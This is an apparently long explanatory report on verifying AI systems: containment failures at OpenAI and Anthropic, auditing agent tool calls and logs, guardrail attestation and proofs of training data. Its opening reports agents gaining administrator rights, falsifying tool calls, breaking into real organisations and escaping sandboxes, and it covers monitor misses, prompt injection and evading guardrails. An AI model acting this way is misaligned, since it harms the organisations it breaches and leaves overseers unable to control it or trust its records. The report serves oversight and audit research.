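By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. METR's investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out. They also found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, which is a problem for any log of an agent's actions. Some agents had communicated through other services that the copy did not cover. The agreed period ended on July 13, but the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that date. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them, and those agents made errors. The report is therefore strong evidence that the agents communicated and attacked Hugging Face, but much weaker evidence that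 they did nothing else.

When Anthropic reviewed its hacking tests, it found that its models had broken into real organisations' systems. It began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Some test machines, set up with an outside firm called Irregular, were connected to the internet without either company knowing, and Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic found three such incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and it had not yet reached the third. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections before the tests, or reading the network logs more thoroughly afterwards, could have exposed the problem sooner.

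The count of three incidents was incomplete. Anthropic reported in its September assessment that its search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The first review had covered only runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, so it depended on the company's beliefs about which runs could do so, and those beliefs had already proved wrong.

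Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automated filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This negative finding rests on an unusually broad search, and finding the four known incidents again shows that the search could recognise such cases. The result still depends on the transcripts being complete and on the judgement of Anthropic's own model. In a separate test, Anthropic found that a new monitor designed to read models' reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. METR has agreed to investigate independently, for eight weeks at first, with access to transcripts from outside the period of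 the incidents.

OpenAI's isolation failed again on September 20, when an internal research model gained limited access to the internet from an environment that was supposed to have none. This time OpenAI's monitoring detected the access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed.

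OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes sandboxing as one layer of the company's current defences, alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access, according to a Chinese news report on the post, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). OpenAI also uses its strongest models to search continually for ways out. By October, such testing had found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated, according to an earlier OpenAI post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. These tests are better evidence than a design document, but they can only show that particular attackers found no further exit in the time they had.

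OpenAI concedes that it cannot guarantee that more capable models will stay inside, so it has also prepared to cut them off if they get out. 凤凰网 reports that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. At one megabyte per second, 35 megabytes could leave in that time. This is a tiny fraction of a large model's weights but enough for about a million encryption keys, and more data could have left before anyone gave the order.

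## Can an operator prove that an agent made no unauthorised tool calls?

An AI agent has to search, read files and send messages, so it cannot do its job in a closed system. Its operator therefore claims only that the agent had permission for every call it made, not that it was isolated. The operator can support this claim for named tools and a fixed period if an auditor can compare the operator's log with a record that the operator did not write. The operator's log alone is not enough, even if it is signed.

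### Calls and permissions

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as any request through which a model causes an outside system to read, write, compute, send, retrieve or act on information. An agent that opens a patient's file or loads a web page therefore makes a call even if it changes nothing, so a claim that an agent never accessed certain data is also a claim about its calls. That claim does not cover data that the operator's software put into the model's prompt, because the agent made no call to get it.

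Whether a call was unauthorised depends on a written rule, and an auditor can check thousands of calls only if a machine can apply the rule. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm whose agent emails documents and which states that "a person approves every external email". The statement does not specify a period, a policy version or a record that could settle it. Zhao rewrites it to cover every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For each email, a permission must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved that permission before the agent sent the email. A program can test this claim, which is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents at once.

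Surapani and colleagues describe Progent, software that already applies such rules by checking the tool's name and the details of each call before the call runs. Other rules depend on what a text means, such as Zhao's example, "discloses no identifying information". No set of log fields can settle whether an agent followed that rule. An operator that wants a checkable claim has to replace it with a stricter one, such as a ban on all email to outside addresses.

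### What a signed log leaves out

Chained hashes and signatures cannot reveal a call that the software never logged. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends emails A and B, both with permission, and logs them. In the second, it also sends email C without permission and does not log it. The two logs are identical, and both have valid signatures. An auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict on both histories, so she can't be sure that the agent sent only authorised emails.

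Even deletions from a log can go unnoticed. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes a log with a built-in check that detects altered or reordered entries but still passes if the last entries, or all of them, are deleted. Only someone who had kept the latest hash would notice the deletion.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in 16 agent frameworks. An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and carries out the calls. The researchers found no framework that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made it write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a model reply in half of them and adding an invented sentence in the other half. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

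The team also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model requests several at once, the harness rejects the request and records neither the request nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Because the harness had rejected these calls, the gaps hid no unauthorised action, but nothing in the records showed that calls were missing.

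Dai and colleagues found the gaps because they kept a second record, which the harness could not alter. A separate process logged all traffic between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. In a test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, including 29 of 30 omissions, and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered records. The test runs were short, lasting at most seven minutes. The method also assumes that the operator is honest, because the operator runs the system that keeps the second record, so it gives an auditor less protection from a dishonest operator than it gives an operator from faulty agent software.

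### A checkpoint that every call must pass

A log is guaranteed to be complete only if no tool call can happen without being recorded. This requires what security engineers call complete mediation, in which every call must pass through one checkpoint that compares it with the rule, records it, and allows or blocks it.

*Governed MCP* (2026) shows how hard it is to prove that an agent made no unauthorised tool calls. It describes a checkpoint in the core of an experimental operating system for agents. The first version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system passed through the checkpoint. The author later built a tool to list the paths, which found 59, and withdrew the claim because the checkpoint covered only 43 of them. Of the other 16, ten reach nothing that needs a check, but six let a program fetch or store data or exchange messages without one. Even the corrected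 count holds only if the list of paths is complete and nobody exploits a flaw in the operating system.

The position of the checkpoint also matters. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions and find that a checkpoint near the model has the most information about the task but is the easiest to bypass. A filter beside the model can read the details of each call the model requests, but misses calls that other software makes directly. An operating system's sandbox can stop a program from deleting files, but can't check whether an email suits the user's task. The service that receives a call can enforce its own rules reliably, but often can identify only whose credentials the caller used. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

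An operator that controls the checkpoint can switch it off or replace it. Running the checkpoint in a trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to solve this problem. The auditor reads the checkpoint's code, confirms that calls have no other way out, and uses attestation to check that the server loaded that code. Whether every call passes through the checkpoint still depends on the code and the system around it.

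### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A guardrail is a filter that checks what an agent receives, says or does. Developers often say their agent has one, but users can't check this, and developers don't want to publish the agent's private instructions. Proof-of-Guardrail lets a developer prove that a particular open-source guardrail ran before the agent replied, while keeping the agent itself private.

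The team tested it with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools and chat on messaging platforms. They ran it in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated environments. In their demonstration, a user on the messaging service Telegram asks the agent whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and asks it to attest its answer. The system handles the request as follows:

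1. Before any user arrives, the developer starts a package that contains a small Linux system, the guardrail and the software that connects them. Amazon's system measures this package. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
2. The package starts a local server that is the agent's only route to a language model. The user's question, any tool calls the model requests and the model's answer all pass through this server, which applies the guardrail to them.
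3. The model, GPT-5.1, advises against the investment. The agent sends this answer to a second server in the package, which obtains a signed document from Amazon's system. The document contains the package's measurement and a hash of the answer.
4. The user types a command to receive the full document. The local server attaches it directly, so the model has no chance to rewrite it.
5. The user works out the expected measurement from the published code, compares it with the one in the document, checks Amazon's signature, and hashes the answer to confirm that it matches.

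The general design hashes the question together with the answer, but the demonstrated version leaves out the question. Its document therefore does not show what the user asked, and a developer could attach the same attested "no" to a different question.

The table gives the average delays. The first two rows come from a set of chatbot conversations, and the next two from a set of factual questions.

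| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing a reply | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing a reply | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |
| Creating the attestation | – | 0.098 s | – |
| Checking the attestation | – | 0.005 s | – |

A chatbot's users would probably accept these delays. The server costs 18.5 times as much, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the whole package has to fit in memory. That is still only about $140 a month. The checks caught every simulated attack (10 changes to the guardrail's code, 100 altered attestation documents and 100 altered replies), but hashes and signatures detect such changes easily.

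Jin and colleagues warn that developers should not advertise the system as proof of safety. The guardrail is public, so a dishonest developer can study it, find ways to get harmful content past it, and build those methods into the private agent. A financial news agent could then give misleading advice with a valid proof attached. Guardrails also make mistakes when no one is trying to evade them, and Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content in these tests. A flaw in the measured package could also let the private agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing the developer to load only text instructions that cannot run as code.

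The experiments also do not show that an agent's tool calls were authorised, because both guardrails judged the content of text, not whether the agent had permission to use a tool. To support that claim, a guardrail would have to contain the permission rule and check every call against it. The local server receives the calls that the model requests, but a script started by one of those calls could make further requests, which the package's network controls would have to catch. Llama Guard 3 ran at an outside provider, so users have to trust that provider's verdicts. They also have to trust Amazon, whose Nitro system does not encrypt memory. Each document covers only one reply, so a set of valid documents does not show that the agent did nothing else.

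### Ways around the checkpoint

A checkpoint controls only the calls that reach it. Anyone who holds the agent's password or access key can contact the service directly, and a developer can run a second copy of the agent outside the enclave. Shared keys make such calls hard to trace. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys. One remedy is a token vault, which holds the key and can make the call itself, so the agent never has the key. The vault prevents direct calls only if nobody has kept another copy of the key, which the operator would also have to prove.

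An agent can also ask another agent to act for it. Suppose an AI travel agent has permission to contact a booking company's agent, which then passes the customer's passport number to a third company. The first operator's log contains one permitted call, and the disclosure appears only in another company's records, if at all. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove which person authorised an action three or four steps down such a chain. In a 2026 survey that Surapani and colleagues cite, only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

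A series of permitted calls can also have a forbidden effect. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send email, but not to email the file's contents. The ban on sending after a file read, described earlier, would prevent this, and more precise systems label sensitive data and track it across calls. It is harder to limit what an agent can work out by combining facts from many permitted reads. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that ties such inferences to the user's original task.

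Attackers can also exploit valid permissions through prompt injection. They hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, and the agent follows them with its user's authority. If the resulting call fits the written rule, the checkpoint lets it through and the log lists it as authorised, although the user never wanted it.

Existing tools work better against careless operators than dishonest ones. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use and found that 15 use technology already in commercial production. But this readiness depends on the deployer cooperating, and Ansari rated none of the mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself.

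### Matching the agent's log with other records

The service that receives a call can keep its own record, which will also include calls that bypassed the checkpoint. In Zhao's imaginary firm, three systems keep records: the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the gateway that all outgoing email must pass. For one email, the permission server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three logs, so this email followed the rule.

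Another email was confirmed only by a click in the agent's chat window. If the permission server's log is complete and contains no matching approval, this one email disproves the firm's claim for the whole month. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every email in the gateway's log to a permission.

Matching can also be inconclusive. In Zhao's last case, the gateway delivered four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao recommends that the auditor report the question as undecidable and name the record that would have settled it, such as an identifier for the program that sent each email.

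Dai and colleagues tried this kind of matching with a real outside company, the model provider. They retrieved its stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched their own second record byte for byte. An operator cannot rewrite the provider's copies, but those copies show only what the model received and requested, not what a tool then did.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a tool call sign a receipt for it. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in an append-only log. Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond of computing time. The agent and its operator cannot forge one without the service's key, but an action that involves no outside service produces no receipt, a service could conspire with the operator, and whoever runs the log could return only some of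 the receipts. Figuera reports that no services had adopted the system as of May 2026.

A claim about one named resource is easier to support than a claim about everything an agent did. If a hospital runs its own patient database and logs every query, that log can show whether an AI company's agent opened a certain record. The auditor needs a reliable way to tell which queries in the log came from the agent, but does not need a list of the agent's other calls. The log would not cover copies of the record held elsewhere.

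### What the standards cover

Matching records from different companies requires shared identifiers and formats, and standards for these are incomplete. Otsuka and colleagues judge that the best-developed part is identifying which program is making a request, for which the SPIFFE standard is already used in production. OAuth, the usual standard for letting software act on a person's behalf, works well when one program acts for one user, but not for chains of agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to connect to tools, does not link a tool call to the permission that authorised it, and records of calls are scattered across separate tools' logs.

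The IETF, an internet standards body, is working on a fuller scheme for agents called AIMS. Its September 2026 draft requires tamper-evident audit records. But as Zhao points out, the minimum record includes the requested action without details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that an agent sent an email, but not to whom. Under the draft, each operator also writes its own rules on what agents may do. Individual contributors have submitted related proposals to the IETF, including one for signed records of the authorisation behind an agent's actions and one for an *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), but neither is a finished standard.

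General standards for AI logs are closer to completion. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* reached the final-draft stage in August 2026. According to the German engineering association VDE, a draft European standard, EN 18229-1, refers to it and should support the EU's AI Act. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2, 2027 for listed high-risk uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Zhao notes that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. He proposes that standards require a second, independent record for every type of consequential action.

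## Can training records prove that a dataset was left out?

An email gateway can keep its own record of an agent's messages, but training usually happens inside the developer's data centre, where no outside party can record it. An auditor who receives a training log therefore has to check it against something else. The best candidate is the model, because its weights should match what the logged training would have produced.

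### Three meanings of "not trained on"

The statement "we did not train on this book" can mean that the training data contained no exact copy of the book. It can also rule out near copies, such as edited, translated or paraphrased versions. In its strongest sense, it means that the book had no influence on the model, even through text written by another model trained on the book. If a developer trains on a chatbot's summary of a novel, the statement is true in the first sense, debatable in the second and false in the third.

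| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| No exact copy | A search of the training data, or of hashes of its passages |
| No near copy or paraphrase | A search of the readable text by a person or program that can recognise a paraphrase |
| No influence | Records of this run, and of every model that supplied its data or starting weights |

All of these searches require the auditor to know which data the run really used. The methods below try to establish that.

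### Proof-of-Training-Data

Training adjusts a model's weights in many steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples, works out how to change every weight so that the model predicts them better, and makes a small change in that direction. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) examines how a developer could use these by-products to prove which data it trained on, and calls any method that does this a Proof-of-Training-Data. In the paper's version, the developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, and rounding differences between machines would still give slightly different weights. The verifier therefore runs tests that need little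 computation on every segment between two checkpoints and retrains only the suspicious ones.

One safeguard ties the random choices in training to the dataset. The developer hashes every item, combines the hashes with a short random number, and uses the result as the seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later deletes even one book from the declared dataset, the seed changes, and the old checkpoints no longer match the starting weights and data order that the new seed produces.

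The cheap tests rely on the fact that models briefly overfit to text they have just seen. The verifier calculates a memorisation score for a piece of text:

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on this text

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so it should drop sharply at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that text. If it doesn't, the training transcript probably lists data that the model did not see at that point.

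Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. Testing 1% of the data added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. The tests detected checkpoints that no training had produced and transcripts stitched together from two runs. They also gave a good estimate of how much of the declared data the developer had skipped.

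To deny falsely that it used a dataset, a developer would commit the opposite fraud, training on extra data and leaving it out of the transcript. The memorisation test missed this even when the extra data made one segment 50% longer, because a verifier can't test text she doesn't know about. Measuring how far the weights moved did reveal the extra training when the segment had 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more if the added text was code from GitHub. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape both tests. In a dispute over a named dataset, the verifier knows which texts to look for and could calculate their scores at each checkpoint, but this is a statistical test of the kind the next section covers.

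Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. It does not apply to reinforcement learning either, because the seed depends on data that does not exist until training is under way. They call their checks "not provably robust" and offer them as an opening proposal.

### Training Witnesses

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, described a system that builds the record while training happens. Software running beside the training program handles each update as follows:

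1. It records a fingerprint of the current weights, a hash of the optimiser's state (the running figures that training uses to scale its changes), and hashes of the batch.
2. The training program carries out the update, and the software records the new weights' fingerprint and the new state's hash.
3. The software derives a random number from the records so far, which decides whether it will replay this update. The trainer has already committed to the result, so it cannot cheat only on the updates that will escape a replay.
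4. In a replay, the software runs the declared update again on the declared batch and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the previous one, and never uses that signing key again.

The weights at the end of one recorded update have to match those at the start of the next, so an unrecorded update between them should leave a mismatch.

The software computes the fingerprint at every update, so the calculation has to be quick. The software multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed set of random directions and keeps a hash of the much smaller result. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to the weights can leave this result the same only if it changes more weights than there are directions in every row it alters. A replay also compares one weight chosen at random, which is more likely to expose a change the more weights it affects.

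In the experiments, the software replayed 1% of updates. If replaying a false update always exposes it, the software has about a 99% chance of catching at least one of 460 false updates, the same odds as for the random checks on chatbot replies described earlier. A single false update would be missed 99% of the time, and Choi and colleagues used batches of 491,520 tokens, enough for more than one long novel. The method is therefore much better at showing that a developer left out a whole library than that it left out one book.

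The proven guarantee is weaker than this calculation suggests when an attacker designs weight changes to evade the fingerprint. Liu and Sharma tried this attack on a 100-million-parameter model, and the fingerprint still detected every change that meaningfully altered the model's behaviour.

They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The largest reference run, which used a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two Nvidia H100 GPUs, took at most 19% longer than ordinary training and used at most 11% more memory. The system detected added, removed and substituted text with near certainty once there was enough of it to poison a model (plant unwanted behaviour in it). The method of Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect added text in the same comparison.

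The software makes the data searchable by hashing every run of a fixed number of consecutive tokens. Anyone who has a passage can hash it the same way and look for a match without reading the rest of the training data. This finds only exact copies, because a paraphrase or translation contains different tokens and so has different hashes.

The type of query determines what the trainer must disclose. A verifier uses a membership query to look for undeclared use of a sample, such as a test question that should have stayed out of training. An exclusion query is used to test a trainer's claim that it withheld a sample. The two overlap because both can concern a sample that should be absent. Both require the model's architecture and its starting and final weights, but an exclusion query also requires the training data, procedure and settings. Companies that sell access to secret models would find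 even a membership query's requirements hard to accept, unless the verifier is an auditor bound to confidentiality.

The weakest part is the software that signs the records, because it runs on the trainer's own machine. The formal proofs assume a cryptographic guarantee that this software ran correctly. The fast version replaces that guarantee with obfuscation, which scrambles the program so that its owner cannot easily extract its keys or change what it does. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption and do not claim that the obfuscation is fully secure. They had an AI agent, Kimi K3, try to produce a false record that would pass, and it failed after eight hours. There was no professional security audit. A company facing a copyright claim of more than a billion dollars could try much harder, and if it succeeded, its signed record would be no better evidence than an agent operator's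 own log.

The trainer might also put forbidden data inside the update program instead of the batches. To check for this, the software extracts a self-contained copy of the program and measures its size, since a program containing a library of books would be conspicuously large.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a program on the trainer's machine. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) define a zero-knowledge proof of training as one that shows a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, while revealing nothing more about the data or the model. The training procedure, often a trade secret, is harder to hide because, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, the public part of the proof essentially contains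 it.

These proofs are still very slow. Kaizen, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each training iteration of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Proofs for larger models cover only low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 survey by Xia, Xu and Wang, proving one such step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a month of training would occupy the same hardware for about 80 years. Full training is harder to prove because it changes every weight.

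*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step. Ten thousand steps at 17 seconds each would take about two days, which a developer might accept for an important model. A laptop can check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible. But they also state that no technical means of verifying training exists today, and Liu and Sharma describe their proposal as a formal sketch that depends on dedicated hardware.

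Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by having the developer prove how well the finished weights predict certain texts, instead of proving how the model was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds for the operations it covered. The paper calls this a proof of training, but the proof does not show which data produced the weights. An auditor could use it to run a statistical test on a secret model, but not to confirm a training record.

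A design called ZkAudit is better suited to proving that data was left out. As Allen and colleagues describe it, the developer first commits to its dataset and weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then choose a calculation and receive the result with a proof that it is correct. In principle, they could request a search for near copies of a book, so the developer could answer a broader question than hashes allow without revealing its data.

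A developer has to commit to its training records before it knows what it will be asked about them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier works on certifying models cryptographically. Most either did not specify when the developer learns the audit data or assumed that the developer's training data or model was trustworthy. A developer that knows the audit data in advance can prepare a model to pass. For the same reason, a commitment first published after an author complains is weak evidence of what the developer trained on.

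### Training inside a TEE

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can provide similar evidence while training runs much closer to normal speed. Asokan describes two such systems in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*. Laminator trains small classifiers inside Intel SGX, and PAL\*M uses an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU for language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Software inside the TEE hashes the training data, the settings and the finished model, and the attestation report covers these hashes. A verifier who trusts the report learns that this model came from this data under these settings.

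Large datasets usually stay on a disk outside the TEE, where the operator could replace a record after the software has checked it. PAL\*M therefore adds each record to a running hash that does not depend on the records' order, so it can detect tampering even when training picks records at random. This added 5.7% to training time and about 1% to fine-tuning time. Attesting how the developer prepared the dataset made preparation take more than 60% longer, but this is needed only once per dataset.

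Developers clean and convert text before training on it, so the training data has a different hash from the original collection. An auditor who had searched the original for pirated books would know little about what the training program read. PAL\*M also attests the preparation and links the two hashes. The auditor still needs access to the data, or an attested program that searches it, because a hash of a whole dataset can't show whether it contains a certain book.

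An earlier prototype, AICert, used a TPM, a security chip found in most servers, to tie a model's weights to its training inputs. Aguirre and Millet (2024) note in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that AICert covered only fine-tuning, worked only with data publicly available online, and had not undergone a third-party audit.

The attacks on TDX described earlier apply here too, so attested training is more convincing when an independent company houses the machines.

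| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Data | 1 billion parameters | About 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining | Tests that known attacks fail but new ones might pass |
| Training Witnesses | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Obfuscated software on the trainer's machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion, low-rank fine-tuning only | About 1,000 times the step itself | The cryptography and the proof software |
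| PAL\*M | 8 billion | About 6% more training time, plus preparation | Intel, Nvidia and whoever houses the machines |

### The forging objection

A verifier with the weights, the checkpoints and the declared data may find that every recorded step is plausible. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that this would not prove that the developer left out a particular item. The paper is about machine unlearning, in which a developer removes the effect of someone's data from a trained model, but the argument applies to any claim that data was not used.

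Each training step uses the average effect of a batch. If two texts would push a certain weight up by 1 and 3 units, their average push is 2. Two other texts that would each push it up by 2 have the same average, so no one can tell from the new weight which pair the developer used. A real model has millions or billions of weights, and a substitute batch has to match the original batch's average push on all of them, at least approximately.

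Large batches make this easier. If single examples produce updates with mean μ and total variance σ², and g is the average update from a batch of *b* examples, then

P(|g − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

The chance that a batch's update lies further than ε from the mean therefore shrinks as the batch grows. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is at most 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Two large batches from the same source will usually produce updates close to the mean, and so close to each other.

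Thudi and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For training steps whose batch had included a particular image, they looked for replacement batches without it. With batches of 1,000 images, a random search found replacements that produced weights only about 0.000001 from the recorded ones. The developer could put these batches in the transcript and deny having used the image, without changing the model.

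They conclude that the same weights, and even the same sequence of checkpoints, can result from training with or without an item. A claim of non-use is therefore about the procedure the developer followed. If a developer trained on a pirated library, its denial would be false even if other books would have led to the same weights.

Later work suggests that such forgeries are easier to detect than the objection implies. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured how much results differ when someone honestly repeats a training step. Existing forgeries often left errors several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who sets her tolerance carefully would notice them. They also cite Baluta and colleagues, who argue that a verifier with the original hardware and software should accept no error at all, and that existing methods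 cannot produce an exact forgery. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding an exact forgery made of valid data may be computationally infeasible even for simple models, but they have not proved it. *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a mathematical analysis, also finds limits on what forging can achieve.

Another reply is to prevent the developer from choosing batches after training. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the declared dataset determines the training order, so a developer that swaps items to hide a book also has to explain a different order. Training Witnesses commits to each batch at the time of the update, which rules out later edits as long as the signing software is secure.

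Even if a developer has to commit to its training records during training, it could still hide its use of a dataset. Thudi and colleagues foresaw that a developer might use what it learned from one run to choose data for another. It could train on the forbidden data without keeping a record, then run a recorded session on substitute data. Comparing rounding errors would not expose this, because the developer really would have computed every step of the recorded session from the declared batches. Thudi and colleagues therefore think that verified computation also needs controls on where the data came from. If the seed fixed the order of the data, it would be much harder to steer the recorded session, but nobody has shown that it would be impossible for a large model.

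### What the record of one run cannot exclude

A developer could also train a model on a pirated library without recording the run, then use the resulting weights as the starting point for a recorded run on clean data. Every update in the record would be genuine, and a search of it for the pirated books would find nothing. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights, because they want their system to support fine-tuning. They assume that a verifier who has those weights could see whether the trainer had hidden a large amount of information in them. This is optimistic, since nobody can tell which books a model was trained on by inspecting its billions of weights.

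Choi and colleagues avoid the problem for models trained from scratch by deriving the random starting weights from the seed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* instead requires the developer to start from a public model, which rules out secret starting weights but doesn't show what data the public model was trained on. To support a claim about the finished model, the records must cover all of its training, beginning with the random starting weights.

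Text from other models causes a similar problem. If a developer trains on a million answers written by a chatbot, a perfect record lists those answers and proves that the run used nothing else, but it doesn't cover the chatbot's own training data. To support a claim that the excluded dataset had no influence, the developer would need equally good records for the chatbot and for any model whose output was used to train it. Few developers could supply them, because so much text on the web now comes from models whose training nobody recorded.

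The record also covers only one set of weights. Aguirre and Millet warn that a dishonest provider could have one model certified and deploy another. Server attestation can show that the model answering users has the certified weights, subject to the weaknesses already described. But no record can show that the developer never trained another model on the disputed data. To rule that out, an auditor would have to account for the developer's other machines, which a later section considers.

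## Can tests on a finished model show that it never saw a dataset?

When a developer's training records are missing or doubtful, an auditor can test the finished model instead. Most available tests look for signs that a model trained on a text. If a developer denies using a dataset, a test that finds no such signs rarely provides evidence that the denial is true.

### How membership inference works

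Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a model was trained on a given text. Like the memorisation score described earlier, it relies on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text from its training data than to similar unseen text. The tester feeds a passage to the model and combines the probabilities it assigned to each successive token into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the tester labels the passage a "member" of the training data.

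The simplest score is the average loss, but loss also depends on how predictable the passage is. A weather report in stock phrases has a low loss in almost any model, and an experimental poem has a high one, whether or not the model trained on them. Other scores are meant to correct for this. The zlib score compares the loss with the passage's size after ordinary file compression, because predictable text compresses well. A reference-based test compares the model's loss with that of a second model that did not train on the passage.

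Researchers usually rate these tests by their AUC, which is the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

### Why early successes did not hold up

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need texts they know were in the training data and texts they know were not. Few developers publish their training data, so early benchmarks relied on dates. WikiMIA, for example, treated Wikipedia text from before 2017 as training data and text from after 2023 as unseen. The two sets also differ in the events and people they mention, so a test could score well by distinguishing old text from new.

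*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports that Duan and colleagues removed this difference in 2024 by drawing members and non-members from the same distribution. The methods they tested then did no better than chance. Das and colleagues found that simple classifiers with no access to the model could beat the best published tests on the older benchmarks.

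Tests on models that process images had the same problem. *OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examined a benchmark on which earlier work had reported an AUC of up to 0.82. On one half of it, a classifier given the images but nothing from the model reached 0.95. On a new set of 6,000 images with members and non-members carefully balanced, the leading tests fell to about 0.5.

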